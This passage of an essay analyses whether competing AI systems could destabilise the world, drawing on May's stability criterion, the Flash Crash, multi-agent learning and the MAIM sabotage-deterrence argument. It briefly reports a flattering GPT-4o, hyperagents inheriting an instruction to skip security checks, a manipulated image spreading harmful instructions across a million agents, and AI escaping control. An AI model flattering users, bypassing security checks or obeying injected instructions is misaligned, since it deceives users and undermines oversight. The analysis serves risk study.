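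Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, find Hendrycks's argument unconvincing as it stands. They distinguish blind competition from directed evolution, using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's framework, in which evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, a talk summary, Boudry compares AI development to dog breeding. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and could likewise select AIs for helpfulness. He thinks AIs are unlikely to become selfish even in a highly competitive race. He still takes selection seriously as a mechanism, and in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* he calls the rival argument, instrumental convergence, "weak and speculative".

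Domestication is a fairly good description of AI development today, since companies decide which models to copy and which to retire. But breeders get the traits they select for, which aren't always the traits they want. People who bred pugs for flat faces also got dogs that struggle to breathe. When OpenAI used people's ratings to help train GPT-4o, it got a model that flattered them. Harmful traits can also persist when nobody selects for them, as when one line of hyperagents kept inheriting an instruction to skip security checks. And if AIs ever controlled their own copying, people would no longer decide which models get copied.

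Landry and Ellen think the only safe course is not to build self-sufficient AI. According to Hendrycks, unprecedented global coordination could prevent the competition and so stop the selection. In the example of agents that make people dependent on them, rules that removed the agents' 10% advantage would keep their share at 1%. If the rules turned the advantage into an equally large disadvantage, their share after 12 years would be about 0.01% instead of half.

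## Would unstable AI systems make the world unstable?

Even if AI systems drifted and nobody could correct them, step 5 of the claim would still need an argument that this would make the world unstable. A stable system can contain an unstable part, as the aircraft in the control example showed once it had a suitable controller. A faulty part may also be easy to remove, as Tay was.

Stable parts can also form an unstable whole. Suppose two trading programs each return to normal after a disturbance, but each also reacts to the other. If *x* and *y* are their distances from normal, then

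*x*′ = −*x* + *ay*, *y*′ = −*y* + *bx*.

When *a* and *b* are both zero, any disturbance dies away. When both are 0.5, a disturbance that pushes the two programs the same way still dies away, but half as fast. When both are 1.5, that disturbance grows, doubling every 1.4 units of time. If *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −1.5, one program imitates the other, while the other does the opposite of what the first does, and the disturbance swings back and forth as it fades. The programs' own tendency to recover is the same in every case, so only the links between them determine whether the pair is stable.

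### May's criterion

In 1972, Robert May's paper "Will a large complex system be stable?" challenged the general belief among ecologists that complex ecosystems were more stable than simple ones. They reasoned that a large network has more ways to absorb the loss of a species. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) calls May's paper "something of a polemic".

May imagined a system of *S* components resting at an equilibrium. Each component, left alone, returns to it at a rate of 1. Any component affects any other with probability *C*, called the connectance. The strength of each effect is a random number, as likely to be negative as positive, with a typical size of σ. In a large system, the equilibrium is almost certainly stable if

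σ√(*SC*) < 1,

and almost certainly unstable if the left-hand side is greater than 1.

Each component receives about *SC* influences from others, each of size σ. Because their signs are random, they partly cancel and typically add up to σ√(*SC*) rather than σ*SC*. Roughly, the system is stable if this combined push is weaker than each component's own tendency to recover.

If the strength is 0.3 and the connectance is 0.1, a system with 100 components is stable, because each component receives about ten influences and 0.3 × √10 is about 0.95, which is below 1. With 150 components, the system is unstable, because 0.3 × √15 is about 1.16, which is above 1. The limit is about 111 components. Even with 100 components, the slowest disturbances take about 20 times as long to fade as they would in an isolated component.

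*Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) notes that such criteria apply beyond ecology, to any system of differential equations resting at an equilibrium. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that AI agents will make many networks larger, because people can copy software easily, and denser, because a general-purpose agent can deal with many kinds of partner. Doubling the connectance to 0.2 in the example raises the figure for 100 components to 1.34, even if no agent changes its objective.

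An agent that drifts could still make the system less stable by recovering more slowly from disturbances. If every component returned to normal at a rate of 0.9 instead of 1, the limit would fall to 0.9, and the system of 100 components would become unstable with the same links.

### Why real networks last

Forests and reefs have far more species than May's random networks seem to allow. According to *Stability of Ecological Systems* (2023), his result remains influential because it draws attention to the structures that keep real ecosystems stable, not because it proves that ecosystems must be unstable.

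One such structure is the way linked components affect each other. Allesina and Tang calculated how the limit changes when, for example, one member of each linked pair gains and the other loses, as with predators and prey. The table uses their formulas with a strength of 0.3 and a connectance of 0.1.

| How linked components affect each other | Condition for stability | Largest stable number |
|---|---|---|
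| at random | σ√(*SC*) < 1 | about 111 |
| one gains and the other loses | σ√(*SC*) < 2.75 | about 841 |
| both gain or both lose, at random | σ√(*SC*) < 0.61 | about 41 |
| both always gain | σ(*S* − 1)*C* < 1.25 | about 42 |

The two trading programs help explain why. A disturbance grows when each program reinforces the other and fades when one counteracts the other. A market in which every program buys because the others are buying resembles the last row of the table, and it becomes unstable with far fewer participants than a market in which some programs sell whenever others buy.

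Structure doesn't always make a network more stable, though. Allesina and Tang also found that networks of predator-prey pairs were less stable when arranged as a realistic food web than when arranged at random.

Larger real networks may also have weaker links. *Modeling biological networks* (2021) cites evidence that species in more diverse microbial communities interact more weakly. A network could grow from 100 members to 400 without getting closer to May's limit if the strength of its links halved from 0.3 to 0.15. An unstable ecosystem may instead lose species until the rest can coexist, in which case the ecosystems we see are partly what remained after earlier collapses. This is less reassuring when applied to AI, because the lost members might be banks or hospitals.

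May's criterion also tests only whether small disturbances to an equilibrium grow. If they do, the system may settle at another equilibrium that people like just as well.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes and soon recovered most of it. The staffs of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, reconstructed the event in *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*.

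That afternoon, with investors already nervous, a mutual fund company used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-frequency traders, whose programs usually hold a position only briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

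All this trading counted as volume, so the selling program kept selling quickly as the price fell. If volume rises from 10,000 to 50,000 contracts a minute, a program set to sell 9% of volume goes from selling 900 a minute to 4,500, even if most of the extra trades are the same contracts changing hands again and again. The program's designers had presumably treated high volume as a sign of many willing buyers.

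An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. Individual shares took longer to recover, because many firms had switched off their trading systems. A few shares sold for a cent and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* reports that later studies found high-frequency trading contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. The selling program followed its instruction throughout, had no influence over its objective and did not improve itself. The crash needed only speed, a badly chosen rule and other programs that reacted to the same prices.

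The pause worked partly because all trading in that contract went through one exchange, which had the authority to stop it. It also worked because some investors had their own view of what the shares were worth and bought once they had time to act. AI agents that deal with one another across many companies and countries have no common exchange, so somebody would have to build an equivalent pause in advance.

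### Agents that learn from one another

Learning can also make a group unstable, even when its members' objectives stay fixed. Suppose two players repeatedly play a game in which each shows one side of a coin. Anna wins if the sides match, and Ben wins if they differ. If Anna starts to favour heads, Ben learns to favour tails, so Anna switches to tails, Ben switches to heads, and so on. Each player is learning sensibly from new data, but their choices may never settle.

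Q-learning, a standard method by which an agent learns the value of its actions, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions. But *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* notes that it can cycle when several agents use it. Automated bidders can have the same problem in auctions whose rules are supposed to make honest bidding the best strategy. Their bids may keep changing and never reach what the bidders think the goods are worth.

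With more agents, learning can become chaotic, meaning tiny differences at the start lead to very different outcomes. In some mathematical models, chaos becomes the norm as the number of agents grows. According to the report, however, there were no known cases of such dynamics in frontier AI systems in early 2025, and most of the evidence came from small, abstract games with simple learning rules.

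A network can also go wrong when its members don't learn. In a small experiment, the same researchers had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, then answer factual questions about them. Its accuracy fell from about 96% at first to below 60% by the eighth rewrite, a loss of roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers each time. The model never changed, so the drift came from changes that accumulated in the articles. The report also cites a simulation by Gu and colleagues in which one manipulated image, passed between up to a million AI agents, could spread harmful instructions to all of them. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the number of agents. If the number of affected agents doubled at each step, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million.

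Agents built on the same few models pose a different problem because their mistakes may not cancel out. In May's example, ten random influences of 0.3 add up to about 0.95, but if all ten push in the same direction, they add up to 3.

The report's proposed remedies include pauses like the one that stopped the Flash Crash, a return to earlier strategies when behaviour passes a threshold, and more variety in the underlying models. For the most important systems, regulators might also limit how many agents interact or how often they update. A company that retrains its model as often as Cursor does might be able to test each version well enough by itself. But if a thousand companies did the same, each model would interact with others that had changed since it was tested.

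### A race that invites sabotage

States can destabilise one another over an AI system that works exactly as its owners intend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues this about an "intelligence recursion", meaning fully autonomous AI research in which a population of AIs designs the next generation. In its example, an AI does world-class research at 100 times human speed, and its owners run 10,000 copies. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year.

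If one state is about to start such a recursion, its rivals have a reason to stop the project early, because the state may gain enough military power to dominate them if it keeps control of the result, and everyone is in danger if it loses control. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

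They argue that sabotage is relatively easy. A state could start with espionage, then covertly corrupt a rival's training runs, then openly launch cyberattacks on a datacentre's cooling or power supply, and finally fire missiles. Burying a datacentre would make construction take three to five times as long and still leave it exposed to hackers and disloyal staff.

If every state expects its rivals to disable any bid it makes for dominance, none has much reason to attempt one. The paper calls this standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence. It argues that the standoff could be stable if states maintain it with care, and that the bid for dominance is the destabilising event.

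Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose that dominance is worth 100 to a state, that a failed attempt costs it 20, and that an attempt succeeds half the time if nobody interferes. The expected value is then

0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 20 = 40,

so the state goes ahead. If sabotage stops 90% of attempts that would otherwise succeed, the chance of success falls to 5% and the expected value to −14, and the state holds back. With these numbers, deterrence works only if sabotage succeeds more than two-thirds of the time.

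The argument doesn't require an AI that sets its own objectives. An obedient superintelligence would threaten its owner's rivals most of all, and an AI could escape control while pursuing a fixed but badly chosen goal. Progress in keeping AI under control could weaken deterrence. If it raised the chance that an undisturbed attempt succeeds from 50% to 90%, sabotage would have to work more than 81% of the time to make the attempt a bad bet.

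### Where deterrence could fail

One of several objections to the comparison with nuclear weapons is that a missile launch is easy to recognise, whereas a self-improving AI system runs in buildings that may look much like other datacentres. Suppose ten of 1,000 large training runs are bids for dominance. If intelligence agencies detect 90% of these but also wrongly flag 5% of the harmless runs, they would flag nine real bids and about 50 harmless runs. Only about 15% of their alarms would be correct, so a state that acted on every alarm would mostly attack ordinary companies.

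Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate this problem. They suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, and that AI inspectors might one day examine code on site and report only whether a project breaks the rules. But they reject a voluntary moratorium partly because nobody can verify one, and inspections under MAIM would face some of the same difficulties. The main difference is that a state caught cheating under MAIM could lose its project.

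States would also have to agree on which AI projects would justify an attack. The paper distinguishes a fully autonomous recursion from AI-assisted research, but laboratories have been automating their research gradually. A rival that waited for full autonomy might act too late. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers commissioned with the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, asks whether the greatest risks come from this ambiguous period before anyone has built AI with general human-level abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues want each power to spell out in advance how it would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on one project for the start of a war. That would help states interpret an attack, but they could still disagree about whether the project had justified it.

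A third weakness is that sabotage may only cause a delay. Nuclear retaliation destroys a country, whereas a laboratory that loses a training run can start another if it has kept its code and staff. In the example, a failed attempt results in a loss of 20. If the loss were 100, even a small chance of sabotage would be enough to deter. The paper mentions threats against targets unrelated to AI, which could increase the loss, but such threats make a dispute over a datacentre more likely to grow into a wider conflict.

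The threat of sabotage could also encourage a state to hide its project or hurry to finish it. The proposed remedy is a formal understanding that nobody will fortify their datacentres, modelled on the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. That treaty covered large, visible installations, which are easier to count than copies of a program.

If AI systems set their own objectives, inspection would become even harder. An inspector who approved a system would know little about what it would pursue a few days later, and its owners could not credibly promise how it would behave. Self-set objectives could therefore make a standoff more fragile, although rivalry and speed are enough to create one.

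Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers, but the claim is difficult to check. Some public government actions in 2026, such as the European Union's delay to its rules on high-risk AI and the British prime minister's warning to a parliamentary committee, looked more like ordinary politics. But a state that covertly sabotaged a rival would want the damage to look like a routine technical failure, so the lack of public evidence doesn't show that nobody has tried.

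### What slow adoption can absorb

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much less disruption. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will transform the economy over decades, because new methods, the products built on them and the adoption of those products move at different speeds. They also expect control to remain mainly with people and organisations, and a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of superintelligence incoherent.

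A set of slides by Narayanan, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, illustrates the stages with language models. The model is an invention, an AI code editor is a product built on it, and people who use the editor to make simple apps are early adopters. Suppose research takes one year, product development two and widespread adoption seven. If AI made research ten times faster and changed nothing else, the whole process would shrink only from 10 years to 9.1.

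Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a self-improving AI would transform the whole economy overnight. It offers less protection against a shock like the Flash Crash, because traders had already adopted the trading programs involved. It limits how quickly people connect AI systems to one another and to things that matter, but once these are connected, a failure can spread in minutes.

Dependence can also grow slowly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe companies and armies handing one decision after another to AI systems to keep up with competitors that do the same, until switching the systems off would cost too much. This process requires competition but no change in any AI's objective, and it could take decades. It would make step 4 of the claim partly true for economic reasons, though slow adoption leaves time to preserve manual alternatives.

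In a follow-up essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Narayanan and Kapoor separate their argument about jobs, which depends on slow diffusion, from their argument about misuse, which depends on *resilience*, meaning defences spread across society. They acknowledge that many readers accept their economic argument but not their views on safety. They also criticise one of the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, as brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint. Three independent defences that each stop 70% of attacks let through 2.7% in total, compared with 5% for a chokepoint that stops 95%. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to resort to more onerous and less effective measures.

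AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including that AI will diffuse slowly, that its progress faces strict "speed limits", and that control is sufficient without alignment. Composer's frequent updates give some support to the objection about diffusion, because software that people already use can change much faster than a hospital or factory can adopt something new.

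Even if AI spreads slowly through the economy, a military rival may fear what an AI system can do inside one datacentre before it has any customers. Slow adoption might still prevent a sudden military monopoly, because armies also take time to build weapons and train soldiers, but cyberattacks need much less new equipment.

Competition doesn't always favour haste, either. Another paper from RAND describes national rivalry over AI as five races, one of which is to manage large-scale risks. It argues that the value of AI depends on how much benefit remains after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. A government that accepted this would have a selfish reason to invest in resilience.

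However, a government deciding whether to sabotage a rival would act on its own forecast. It would have little reason to attack if it expected adoption to take decades, but it might attack if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage within a year, even if Narayanan and Kapoor were right.
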